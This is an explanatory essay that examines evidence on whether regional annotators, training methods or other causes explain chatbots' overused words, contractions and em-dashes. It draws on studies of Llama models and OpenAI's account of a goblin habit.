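- Standard error: 0.524 ÷ 33.2 = 0.0158
- Distance from a coin toss: 0.524 − 0.5 = 0.024
- z against 0.5: 0.024 ÷ 0.0158 = 1.5

A z of 1.5 gives a p-value of about 0.13, which is not significant by the usual standard. The 95% range for the true preference is 49.3% to 55.5%. Juzek and Ward do not report this recalculation, but it uses only their numbers.

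The chi-square test checks whether raters preferred these particular 30 word-heavy abstracts to their partners, and they may well have. It is much less certain that they would prefer another 30, which is what the recalculation estimates. By the model's estimates, about four-fifths of the uncertainty comes from having so few pairs, so recruiting thousands more people to judge the same pairs would hardly help.

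The pairs containing "nuanced" fit poorly with the hypothesis that raters liked Llama's favourite words. They had by far the widest gaps in score, so they should have shown this preference most clearly, but raters chose the word-heavy version only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" had begun to stand out as "delve" had, though they noticed the pattern only afterwards and say it needs more data. The score may also be a poor measure of what raters were responding to. Excluding these pairs and quoting 54.5% as the real result would be a mistake, because removing unfavourable cases will strengthen any average.

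### What the experiment leaves open about region

Juzek and Ward conclude that workers from the Global South are now influencing the language of technology used worldwide. But their result would be the same if everyone had this preference. If 400 people in Ohio and Yorkshire had judged the same abstracts and also favoured the word-heavy ones 52.4% of the time, the preference would not be specifically African. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the raters' background or the task itself explains the choices.

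The experiment also doesn't test "delve", because Juzek and Ward had removed it along with "intricate", "underscores" and similar words. People who like "reliance" might have liked "delve" before it became notorious, but that is a guess. The participants also read biomedical abstracts, whereas annotators mostly see everyday questions and answers. In their earlier paper, Juzek and Ward proposed that a taste formed on academic writing in general could affect a model's scientific prose.

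Finally, the two abstracts in a pair differed in more than a few words. Llama wrote each from scratch, so one may have been clearer or better organised. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and found no obvious pattern of this kind, but a subtle one could have caused a difference as small as 2.4 percentage points.

### From a slight preference to a habit

Suppose the 52.4% is real. It sounds too small to matter, since a reader with this preference would pick the plain version almost as often. Training can enlarge it a great deal, and the size of the effect follows from the formula that turns scores into choices, known as the Bradley-Terry model. An annotator picks the better-scoring of two answers 52.4% of the time when the gap between their scores is

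ln(0.524 ÷ 0.476) ≈ 0.096

The strength of the penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point is usually written β. If training runs until it reaches the best possible balance of reward against penalty, the result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

DPO, which Meta used for Llama 3, aims at the same result. For two answers whose rewards differ by 0.096, the odds of getting the word-heavy one grow by a factor of exp(0.096 ÷ β). That is about 2.6 when β is 0.1, a common choice, and about 6.8 when β is 0.05. If every answer were either plain or word-heavy, the shares would change like this:

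| Word-heavy answers before | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 87% |
| 10% | 23% | 43% |
| 1% | 3% | 6% |

So a preference too slight for annotators to notice in themselves could become an obvious habit in a chatbot. Juzek and Ward cite earlier work in which subtle preferences about formatting, such as bold type and emoji, disproportionately affected models. A later section describes a documented case involving goblins.

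The calculation also enlarges the uncertainty. At β = 0.1, the range of 49.3% to 55.5% corresponds to a change in the odds between a one-quarter fall and a ninefold rise. The calculation also assumes that the reward model measures the preference accurately and that training reaches the optimum, and neither assumption is likely to hold exactly.

Reversing the same calculation gives the strength of preference needed to explain a particular word's rise. "Nuanced" was about 84 times as common in Llama's Instruct model as in its base model. If annotators' liking for the word were the only cause, they would have had to favour answers containing it about 61% of the time if β were 0.1, or 56% if β were 0.05. Juzek and Ward's raters chose the abstracts with "nuanced" less than half the time, so either Meta's annotators had different preferences or the word became more common for some other reason.

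### Age, haste and style

Juzek and Ward offer explanations that don't depend on regional English, one of which is the annotators' age. Annotators tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Language normally changes as each generation brings its own preferences, and chatbots might have sped this up by learning from people in their twenties and thirties. If so, a young Londoner should share the preference but an older Nigerian should not.

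Another possible explanation is haste, since noticing words that sound competent takes less time than checking whether an answer is right. The experiment was poorly suited to testing this. Its participants earned $15 an hour, far more than many real annotators, and Juzek and Ward excluded people who rushed, which would have removed much of the effect if haste causes the preference.

Haste may only strengthen a general tendency to take polished style as a sign of good content. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, Juzek said that people used to connect the two too quickly, and that ChatGPT broke the link. In the earlier paper, Juzek and Ward point out that chatbots have made style a bad guide to quality by producing fluent text on any subject, and that, ironically, the chatbots may have learned that style from annotators who relied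 on it.

Readers' training seems to matter too. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares excerpts by human writers with excerpts by chatbots given only a prompt. The 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred the human prose on quality by odds of more than seven to one, while the 516 college-educated general readers preferred the AI prose by odds of 1.8 to one. A study that compared Kenyan teachers with American novelists would therefore find a large difference and might attribute it to nationality rather than training.

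### Follow-ups in 2026

Recent work has found the same kind of overuse in many more models. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, had base and post-trained versions of six model families complete 42,000 PubMed abstracts. They measured the share of 50-word passages that contained each word. If a word appears in 10% of human passages, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the post-trained model's, its use rose by 8 percentage points during post-training. They subtract the base model's 2-point excess over human writing and attribute the remaining 6 points to post-training.

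By this measure, the largest shifts include "furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial", but also "these" and "to". Juzek and colleagues think models are exaggerating wording that was already typical of scientific writing. All six model families shifted, although their developers are in the United States, France, China and the United Arab Emirates. Nigerians or Kenyans are unlikely to have supplied the decisive labels for all of them, though some models may have learned the wording from an older chatbot's answers.

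In *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) used the same texts to study the words' origins. Post-training mostly moved the models away from Germanic vocabulary and towards words from French and Latin, such as "enhance", which have sounded more formal in English since a French-speaking elite ruled England. They suggest that the models are drifting towards a "language of prestige". Such a drift would be consistent with annotators mistaking formality for quality, and with Olang's memories of Kenyan composition lessons. But neither analysis involved human raters, and neither can separate the effect of preference labels from that of example answers.

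The habit also appears in other languages. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini complete 100,000 English news sentences. "Emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of its completions and in 16 of the human ones. Verbs with that meaning were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, including Czech, Turkish and Chinese. A regional fondness for one English verb would not easily explain this. Juzek mentions feedback that is mostly in English as one possible cause, since a preference learned in one language may carry over to words with similar meanings in others. If so, annotators pass on something broader than vocabulary, such as a liking for sentences that stress the importance of their subject.

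No published experiment has yet given the same choice of words to raters in several countries. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) comes closest in design. It had annotators in India and Nigeria judge the same sets of three stories, because cultural background might affect what seems similar. But they judged similarity, not quality, and each set got only one judgement from each country. When an Indian and a Nigerian disagreed about a set, there is no way to tell whether two Nigerians would have disagreed as well.

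The largest comparison of preferences by country covers only Britain and the United States. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* draws on 23,707 people who talked to two unnamed chatbots and chose between them. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained about 1% of the differences in how people judged, such as whether they decided on style or substance. Yet models from DeepSeek and Qwen ranked three or four places higher among Americans than among Britons, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked higher among Britons by about as much. Prolific explains that a difference too small to predict any one person's vote can still shift an average over thousands of people. A reward model also learns from thousands of pooled votes, so it could pick up an equally small regional preference, if one exists.

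Other evidence suggests that many people like AI prose. In a survey for *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), people from several language regions read story summaries in their own languages and consistently preferred morals written by AI to those written by people, possibly because the AI morals were more fluent. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to find scientific texts clearer and more exciting after a language model had revised them, although some clearly favoured the originals. If people in many places like this kind of writing, African annotators could have encouraged it without having unusual tastes.

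### An experiment that would isolate region

To isolate the effect of region, researchers would have to give the same pairs of chatbot answers to raters in countries such as Nigeria, Kenya, the Philippines, India, Britain and the United States, and match the groups by age, education and annotation experience. The answers should be ordinary ones, and those in each pair should differ only in a single word or phrase, such as "this guide delves into" and "this guide looks at". There should be hundreds of pairs, because much of the uncertainty in Juzek and Ward's result came from having only 30.

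Three kinds of word would be worth including:

- words that chatbots overuse, chosen where possible before the public has started to mock them
- words typical of one variety of English, such as "kindly" for "please"
- formal words that chatbots do not overuse, such as "ascertain"

If Nigerians favoured even "kindly" no more than Americans did, the test would probably be too weak to detect regional taste. If they favoured "ascertain" as much as "delve", they would be favouring formal words in general, and researchers would still have to explain why chatbots adopted "delve" but not "ascertain".

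Half the raters in each country should work under a time limit. A preference that appeared in every country, but only among the timed raters, would suggest an effect of haste, while one that appeared in Lagos with or without the limit, but not in London, would suggest a regional difference.

The experiment would need about 6,800 ratings from each country to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a group at 52.4% from one at 50%, even if every rating were independent. With 19 usable ratings per person and Juzek and Ward's exclusion rate, researchers would have to recruit about 670 people per country.

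Researchers could then train copies of one base model, each on a different country's labels, and count the words in their output. Juzek and colleagues propose a simpler version, in which researchers add a known amount of bias to the training data and check whether it shows in the model. Repeating this with real labels from Nigeria and the United States instead of artificial bias would show whether a regional preference survives training and how much training amplifies it.

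## Llama before and after Nigerian workers lost access

Chooi looked for regional influence in a chatbot's whole style, whereas word counts and rating experiments test one word at a time. Chooi compared two Meta models that probably had different annotators. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Between those releases, in March 2024, Scale AI shut Nigerians out of Remotasks. If Nigerians helped train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, Llama 2 should write a little more like a Nigerian. Chooi found a tiny difference in that direction, but several other things could have caused it.

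### The design

Chooi picked Nigeria because of Hern's argument about "delve". Two models from one company should have more similar training text and methods than models from rival companies. Chooi skipped Llama 3 because Meta released it six weeks after the lockout, so Nigerians could still have worked on it.

Chooi compared each assistant with its base model, as Juzek and Ward had done with Llama 2. The differences between the two should include any influence of the annotators, along with the effects of everything else in post-training.

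The four models were Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, each as a base model and as an assistant. Chooi gave them every prompt in AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two standard test sets. One prompt asks for actors who started on Broadway, and another for a travel blog post about Hawaii. Chooi then compared the answers with the written part of the Nigerian corpus, about 400,000 words, and with an 8.9-million-word sample of the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA) that excluded its speech and television files.

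### Measuring the distance between two styles

The comparison uses bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring words. For example, "it is not clear" contains the bigrams "it is", "is not" and "not clear". Bigrams capture vocabulary and some grammar and phrasing, but not larger features such as an answer's organisation.

Chooi worked out how often each bigram occurs in each collection, then measured how far apart the collections were with the Jensen-Shannon distance. This is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, define as

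D(p, q) = H((p + q) ÷ 2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

p and q are the two texts' bigram frequencies, and H is entropy, which is high when a random draw is hard to predict. The formula pools the two texts in equal parts and measures how much less predictable the pool is than the texts are on average. The distance is 0 when both texts use the same bigrams at the same rates, because pooling them changes nothing, and 1 when they share no bigrams.

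Suppose two writers use only two bigrams. One writes "it is" three times out of four and "it's a" the rest of the time, and the other does the reverse. Each has an entropy of 0.811 bits. Their pooled writing uses each bigram half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. The divergence is therefore 0.189, and the distance is 0.43.

### The result

| Model | Distance to Nigerian corpus | Distance to American corpus | Gap |
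|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, Instruct | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The gap is the American distance minus the Nigerian one, so a bigger gap means the model is relatively closer to the Nigerian corpus. To compare the two models, Chooi used difference-in-differences, a method economists use to estimate the effect of an event. They measure the change in a group the event affected and subtract the change in a group it did not. Here the changes are those that occurred during post-training:

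- Llama 2: 0.0182 − 0.0149 = 0.0033
- Llama 3.1: 0.0133 − 0.0149 = −0.0016
- Difference: 0.0033 − (−0.0016) = 0.0049

Chooi concludes that post-training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it. That is true only relative to American English. In absolute terms, post-training moved both models away from both corpora:

| | Further from Nigerian corpus by | Further from American corpus by |
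|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.0033 | 0.0066 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.0176 | 0.0160 |

This kind of move away from human writing is common. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that base models, including Llama 3.1, often write more like people than post-trained models do. This doesn't refute Chooi, because the American corpus is there to subtract whatever makes an assistant sound like an assistant. But the move away from both corpora now needs explaining more than the possible Nigerian influence does. On average, Llama 3.1 moved about 0.012 further from the two corpora than Llama 2 did, which is more than twice the 0.0049 that might be Nigerian influence. Something in Meta's post-training had changed considerably, and it pushed the model away from both American and Nigerian writing.

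### "It is" and "it's"

To find out which bigrams lay behind the result, Chooi gave each one a score, the product of two numbers. One is how much more common the bigram is in the Nigerian corpus than in the American one. The other is how much more its frequency rose in Llama 2's post-training than in Llama 3.1's. A bigram scores highly if both numbers are positive, or if both are negative. The first kind could be a Nigerian trait that Llama 2 picked up, and the second an American trait that Llama 3.1 picked up. The ten highest-scoring bigrams of each kind were:

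| Nigerian corpus and Llama 2 | American corpus and Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|
| of the | do you |
| it is | it's a |
| in the | and a |
| and the | i was |
| should be | to a |
| that the | and then |
| is not | it's not |
| can be | trying to |
| such as | like a |
| by the | more than |

The left-hand column contains the more formal "it is" and "is not", while the right contains the contractions "it's a" and "it's not". Chooi connects this with schooling, because most Nigerians learn English in class rather than at home, and formal English is a mark of education. Chooi cites the linguist Farooq Kperogi, who reports that Nigerians use "colloquial English" to mean bad English. An annotator with this background might well prefer an answer that uses "it is".

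In a 2018 survey at the University of Jos, 87% of students said they used contractions in their writing. Chooi replies that people would hardly run such a survey unless contractions still carried a stigma. That may be so, but annotators tend to be young graduates, and if 87% of students ignore the stigma, it seems a weak basis for an effect on a chatbot.

Formality could also be an ordinary result of using language models. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found half as many pronouns in essays people wrote with a language model as in essays they wrote alone, and 14% more nouns. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed ten families of open models through each stage of post-training. In all ten, training on preference pairs made the model less likely to answer an informal request informally, though replies still adapted to formal requests. The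 study measured whether models adapt to their users' language and did not count contractions, but it suggests that preference training favours formality in models with quite different histories.

Chooi anticipates this objection and answers that a general drift would have made both Llamas avoid contractions, whereas Llama 3.1 moved towards them. The published list doesn't show whether Llama 3.1 did, because the score records only the difference between the two models. Suppose post-training cut "it's a" by 5 uses per 10,000 bigrams in Llama 2 and by 1 in Llama 3.1. Both models would use the contraction less, but it would still appear in the right-hand column. According to the paper's abstract, Llama 2's chat model used "significantly fewer contractions", but the paper gives no rates or statistical test. Counting contractions in the four sets of answers would show whether Llama 3.1 moved towards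 them.

### Genre and corpus size

The two columns seem to differ at least as much by genre as by country. "I was", "and then" and "like a" are typical of stories, while "such as", "should be" and "by the" are typical of explanations. COCA contains a lot of fiction, so a chatbot that told more stories would become more like the American corpus even if all its annotators were Nigerian.

The answers about Hawaii that Chooi prints suggest this could have happened. Llama 2's chat model wrote a short introduction and a numbered list of things to do, beginning with a luau. Llama 3.1's told the trip as a story, beginning "As I stepped off the plane in Honolulu". Each excerpt contains only one contraction, "I'll" in Llama 2's and "I'm" in Llama 3.1's. Both answers come from a single prompt, but Chooi acknowledges the general problem and says that differences in subject matter between the corpora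 might explain the result better than style does.

The base models support the same conclusion. Annotators had not worked on either one, and both learned mostly from a web that Chooi describes as predominantly American, yet both are closer to the Nigerian corpus. Their gap of 0.0149 is three times the effect Chooi is trying to explain, and annotators' nationality can't account for it.

The American sample is also much larger than the Nigerian corpus, at 7.0 million bigrams against 0.4 million. Gerlach and colleagues showed that estimates of the Jensen-Shannon divergence are too high in finite samples. Even two samples from the same source will seem to differ, because each contains rare words that the other lacks. The error shrinks slowly as the samples grow, and it is probably larger for bigrams, since far more of them are rare.

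Shade and Altmann (2023) showed mathematically in *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* that the size of the error also depends on how unequal the two texts are in length. But when they tested the measure on word frequencies in real books, it was fairly robust to differences in length. Chooi used the same two corpora for all four models, so much of the error should cancel in the subtraction, though it may not cancel to within 0.0049. Cutting the American sample to 400,000 bigrams and repeating the calculation would be an easy way to check.

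### A difference without a margin of error

Chooi reports no uncertainty for the 0.0049. The models choose their words partly at random, so a second run would have produced different answers and a different figure. One could redraw the prompts at random many times and recalculate the figure to see how much it varies.

Even that would leave out the larger uncertainty, which is that the study has only one model of each kind. Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Here, the gap would have to change equally in Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 if the same people had labelled the data for both. The base models' identical gaps suggest that the two started from a similar place, but do not show that they would have changed by the same amount.

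Economists often test the assumption by checking whether the groups followed similar trends before the event. They also prefer many groups, and *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (2022) warns that standard methods can perform poorly when the event affected only a few. With one model on each side, anything that differed between the two rounds of post-training could be the cause.

Meta released both models in several sizes, which allows a slightly better comparison. Chooi suggests repeating the test with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is closer in size to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. If the result changed by 0.005 between sizes of Llama 2, the original finding would be indistinguishable from noise.

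### Who worked on which Llama

No document shows that Nigerians worked on Llama 2. Chooi thinks Meta very likely used Scale AI, pointing out that Meta later bought 49% of the company. That is reasonable, but Meta bought the stake two years after Llama 2 and declined to discuss its relationship with Scale when AFP asked. Even if Scale supplied the labels, it had workers in many countries, and some of its work, such as labelling laser scans for cars, involved no English prose.

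Meta's account, *Llama 2* (2023), names no vendors or countries. It describes a screening process for annotators, which included tests of grammar and writing style, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers train their models. These tests could have excluded people whose English was noticeably regional, though the survey notes that the screening may have applied only to annotators who wrote example answers.

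It is also not certain that Llama 3.1 was free of Nigerian labels. Meta put it through six rounds of post-training, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that in each round Meta trained the reward model on all the preference labels available at the time. Nigerian workers lost access on 7 March and Meta released the model on 23 July, so labels that Nigerians made in February could still have been in use in June. Nigerians could also have kept working after March through accounts registered elsewhere, like those AlgorithmWatch found for sale.

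If a change of annotators did cause the difference, the loss of Nigerian workers was not necessarily the reason. Scale also cut off workers in Kenya and Pakistan that month. Kenyan schools teach a formal English too, so losing Kenyan annotators might have had a similar effect.

### What else Meta changed

The assistants also went through different post-training. For Llama 2, annotators wrote 27,540 example prompts and answers and made more than 1.4 million comparisons. Meta added public preference data to train its reward models, including data from Anthropic's early project, whose annotators were largely American. It then used the reward models to pick the best of several answers, trained Llama 2 on those, and applied conventional reinforcement learning only at the end.

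Meta picked answers this way only with its largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the chosen answers. The 13-billion-parameter model that Chooi tested therefore learned partly from the largest model's answers, and any Nigerian influence on those answers reached it indirectly.

For Llama 3, Meta replaced the reinforcement learning with DPO. Most of the training data was by then the output of models. In later rounds, Meta also gave the model instructions on tone and style when generating answers to train on, which is about as direct an influence on formality as a developer can have. Engineers removed surplus emoji and exclamation marks and reduced the number of answers with phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize". (Cutting "I'm sorry" would by itself have made contractions rarer in Llama 3.1, so not all of these changes favour the same explanation.)

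Llama 3's annotators also sometimes edited the answer they had chosen, and Meta ranked the edited version above both the chosen and rejected answers. Any annotators who replaced the Nigerians could therefore have put some of their own wording into the model. Llama 3.1's style may reflect any new annotators, the instructions on tone, the switch to DPO or all of these, and researchers can't separate their effects by studying only the finished models.

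### Three other Englishes

Chooi proposes repeating the comparison with other national corpora, to see whether Llama 2 moved closer to each country's English, relative to American English, than Llama 3.1 did. Kenyans lost access to Remotasks at the same time as Nigerians, but Filipinos did not. New Zealand would serve as a control, since few New Zealanders are likely to have worked as annotators.

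| Corpora that show the shift | Most natural reading |
|---|---|
| Nigeria and Kenya | The shift follows the countries that lost access, as Chooi's explanation predicts |
| Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines | Llama 2 was closer to formal, school-taught English in general, and the lockout need not have mattered |
| All four | The American corpus is the odd one out, probably because of its genres or size |
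| Nigeria only | Nigerians mattered and Kenyans did not, or the Nigerian corpus has some quirk |

The first row would be good but not conclusive evidence for an imprint. Philippine English is fairly close to American English, so a shift towards it would be hard to detect, and finding no such shift would mean less than finding no shift towards New Zealand English.

The New Zealand corpus could also replace the American one. The national parts of the International Corpus of English follow a common plan of 500 texts of about 2,000 words each, 200 of them written. Comparing Nigeria with New Zealand would therefore remove most of the difference in size and much of the difference in genre. The match would still be imperfect, since the Nigerian corpus has 902 texts, according to VARIENG's *International Corpus of English*. The manual for the East African corpus, ICAME's *ICE EA*, also says that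 its compilers could not find every kind of text the plan called for.

Nobody seems to have published these checks or a replication, although Chooi's code is public and generating all the answers took about two hours of computing.

### Putting a dialect in on purpose

Other researchers have traced style to stages of training, but apparently not to annotators in a particular country. The closest to a controlled test is an experiment by Kou and colleagues, who wanted chatbots to answer people in their own variety of English. They repeated the preference training of OLMo-2, a small open model with one billion parameters, with extra pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but the preferred one was in African American English or Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) and the rejected one was in Standard English.

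Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect on how well the model matched its users on dialect features it had not been trained on. The 20,000 new pairs made up 14% of the total. With 60,000 new pairs, or 33% of the total, the model matched its users better in all four training runs. But it also began to use dialect with people who had written in Standard English, at 0.10 to 1.06 features per 100 words, while the control models used none.

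So preference labels alone can put a regional variety into answers for people who do not speak it, which is the kind of effect Chooi was looking for. It took many such labels, though, with a third of all the pairs favouring dialect every time. Real annotators choose between two answers by a chatbot that hardly ever writes in a regional variety, so few of their choices could favour one. But almost any two answers could differ in their contractions, so a mild dislike of "it's" could influence a large share of an annotator's choices.

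## Goblins and em-dashes: habits with other suspected causes

In late 2025 ChatGPT began to mention goblins unusually often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to make the chatbot sound nerdy, and its account doesn't suggest that where annotators lived played any part. Nobody has established why many chatbots use so many em-dashes (—), but the case for blaming African annotators is weak here too.

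### How the goblins got in

*Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI's April 2026 account, begins with complaints that GPT-5.1 was too familiar with users. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, and it was not alarmed by the rise at the time.

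The creatures became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one called "Nerdy" came with instructions to be playful and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

Playful instructions alone might produce a few mentions of goblins, so OpenAI also examined the model's training. It compared the scores of answers the model gave during reinforcement learning, setting those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" against answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

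A reward unaffected by goblins would favour answers containing them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but 21 is the smallest that fits the reported share (16 out of 21). If the datasets were independent, such a reward would favour goblin answers in at least 16 of 21 only about 1% of the time. OpenAI has not published the size of the advantage either. Answers with goblins may also be funnier in other ways, so the reward could have favoured the jokes rather than the goblins themselves.

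OpenAI doesn't explain why its reward favoured answers that mentioned creatures, or whether annotators' labels went into it. People asked to pick the nerdier answer may have preferred the ones with goblins. Even so, they would have been following OpenAI's request for playfulness, much as InstructGPT's annotators were probably following instructions when they rewarded hedging about the cannonball and the pumpkin.

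### From one personality to all of them

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. As an invented example, if mentions rose from 20 to 60 per thousand Nerdy answers, they might rise from 1 to nearly 3 per thousand ordinary ones. The same model writes both kinds of answer, and a change that makes a word more likely in one setting can easily make it more likely in another.

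The habit could also spread through training data:

1. The reward favours a playful answer that compares a software bug to a goblin.
2. Training makes such answers more common, so more of the model's practice answers contain goblins.
3. The developer picks some practice answers as examples for a model to imitate.
4. That model learns the goblins along with everything else, even if nobody uses the Nerdy reward again.
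5. It writes more goblins of its own, and some of those answers can become examples in turn.

OpenAI searched the example answers for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. So OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and "other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant.

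GPT-5.5 is good evidence that a habit can outlast the setting that encouraged it. It is less clear how much the reused answers contributed to this, because OpenAI does not report training a version without them.

### The same audit for "delve"

OpenAI could investigate the goblin habit because it had the reward scores, the practice answers and the training examples. Outsiders usually have only the finished chatbot, or at best the chatbot and its base model.

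To audit "delve" in GPT-3.5, OpenAI could start by using the reward model to score thousands of answers before and after changing "delve into" to "look at" wherever it fits. This would be a stricter test than the goblin comparison because the two versions of each answer would otherwise be identical. If the scores fell whenever "delve" was replaced, the reward model favoured the word itself.

OpenAI would also count how often the word appears in the output of copies of the model saved during training. A jump after the model had learned to imitate written examples would suggest that the habit came from whoever wrote them, whether annotators or another model. If the count rose during reinforcement learning instead, the preference labels would be the more likely source.

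To find out whether annotators' region mattered, OpenAI would need to know which country each label came from. It could train one reward model on all the labels, a second without those from Kenya and Nigeria, and a third without an equal number chosen at random. If the reward for "delve" fell much more in the second model than in the third, that would be strong evidence that region mattered. The results would only be as reliable as the location records, which would be wrong for some people using bought accounts.

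A simple comparison of Kenyans' choices with Americans' would probably fail for lack of examples. If each of InstructGPT's 33,000 ranking prompts had six 100-word answers, the answers would total about 20 million words. A model that used "delve" three times per million words would have produced it only about 60 times. The audit must detect even a slight preference, because training can amplify one, and 60 cases divided among several countries are far too few for that.

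OpenAI does not seem to have published an audit of this kind for "delve".

### Counting dashes in Nigerian English

In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, the software engineer Goedecke tested whether annotators' English could explain the habit. Em-dashes equalled 0.022% of the word count in a dataset of Nigerian English, compared with 0.25% to 0.275% for recent English in a historical study of punctuation. On these figures, Nigerians use about a twelfth as many dashes as other writers, so Goedecke rejected the regional explanation for em-dashes while accepting it for "delve".

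But the two figures may not cover the same marks. Goedecke counted em-dashes, whereas the passage he quotes from the study refers to "the dash", which could include the shorter en-dash (–) and two hyphens in a row. Lumley (2025) points out in *A fine line* that some people type hyphens because a standard keyboard has no key for the longer marks. A count of em-dashes would miss the pair of dashes in "the meeting - if it happens - is on Friday".

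The way dashes are encoded and counted can greatly affect the result. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,262 papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. The papers from 1982 to 1990 contain no em-dash characters because of how the proceedings were scanned and encoded. But the combined rate of em-dashes, en-dashes, double hyphens and spaced hyphens stayed between 0.68 and 1.41 per 1,000 words in every year up to 2025.

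Em-dash rates also vary with the kind of writing. Goedecke's Nigerian figure is 0.22 per 1,000 words, while the rate ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 in eight published essays that Freeburg (2026) used as a human baseline in *The Last Fingerprint*. Goedecke does not say what the Nigerian dataset contains, and text messages, for example, would have few em-dashes wherever they came from. His comparison therefore does not support or refute the regional theory.

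The timing is a better argument against it. According to Goedecke, GPT-3.5 did not use em-dashes, GPT-4o used about ten times as many as its predecessor, and GPT-4.1 used even more. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, over a year after Scale AI shut Kenyans and Nigerians out of Remotasks. Some may have kept working through other accounts or vendors, but it would be odd for their influence to grow after so many had lost access.

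Overuse of "delve" does not always come with overuse of the em-dash. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) reports that seven of 13 models used "delve into" at more than ten times the baseline rate, while em-dashes across the models fell to 18.4% of their baseline rate.

### Old books, popular taste and Markdown

Goedecke's own explanation is that developers ran short of good modern text and began scanning printed books, many of them old. The historical study found that dashes peaked around 1860, at about 0.35% of words. Court filings show that Anthropic began scanning books in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar.

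Old books may have contributed to the habit, but they cannot account for all of it. The 1860 peak is 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words, while Freeburg measured 10.6 in GPT-4.1's essays. *Moby-Dick*, which Goedecke offers as an extreme case, has 1,728 em-dashes in roughly 210,000 words, or about eight per 1,000. A model that faithfully reproduced Victorian punctuation would therefore use fewer dashes than GPT-4.1 does. Goedecke also wonders why chatbots don't sound more like *Moby-Dick* in other ways if old books are responsible.

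A taste for conversational prose might explain the rest. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast host that his team had added more em-dashes because users liked them, and that there were now too many. Altman is in a position to know, but his remark doesn't show how OpenAI did this or how much of the habit it explains. If he is right, the preference was that of ChatGPT's users, who live almost everywhere.

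Others have suggested that dashes save tokens, the small units of text that a model produces one at a time. Lumley describes an analysis by Maria Sukhareva that combines this idea with the explanation based on older books. Goedecke replies that a comma is often just as short, and that a chatbot trying to be brief could cut unnecessary words instead.

Freeburg has a different theory, based on Markdown, a simple way of formatting web text in which hyphens mark list items and rows of dashes separate sections. Models learn from a lot of Markdown, and Freeburg argues that they come to treat dashes as boundaries between ideas. An instruction to write plain prose then removes the headings and bullet points but leaves the em-dash, because it is ordinary punctuation. To test this, Freeburg asked 12 models for essays on everyday subjects, with and without an instruction to avoid Markdown. These are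 some of the results:

| Model | Em-dashes per 1,000 words | When told to avoid Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 (DeepSeek) | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 3.53 | 0.00 |
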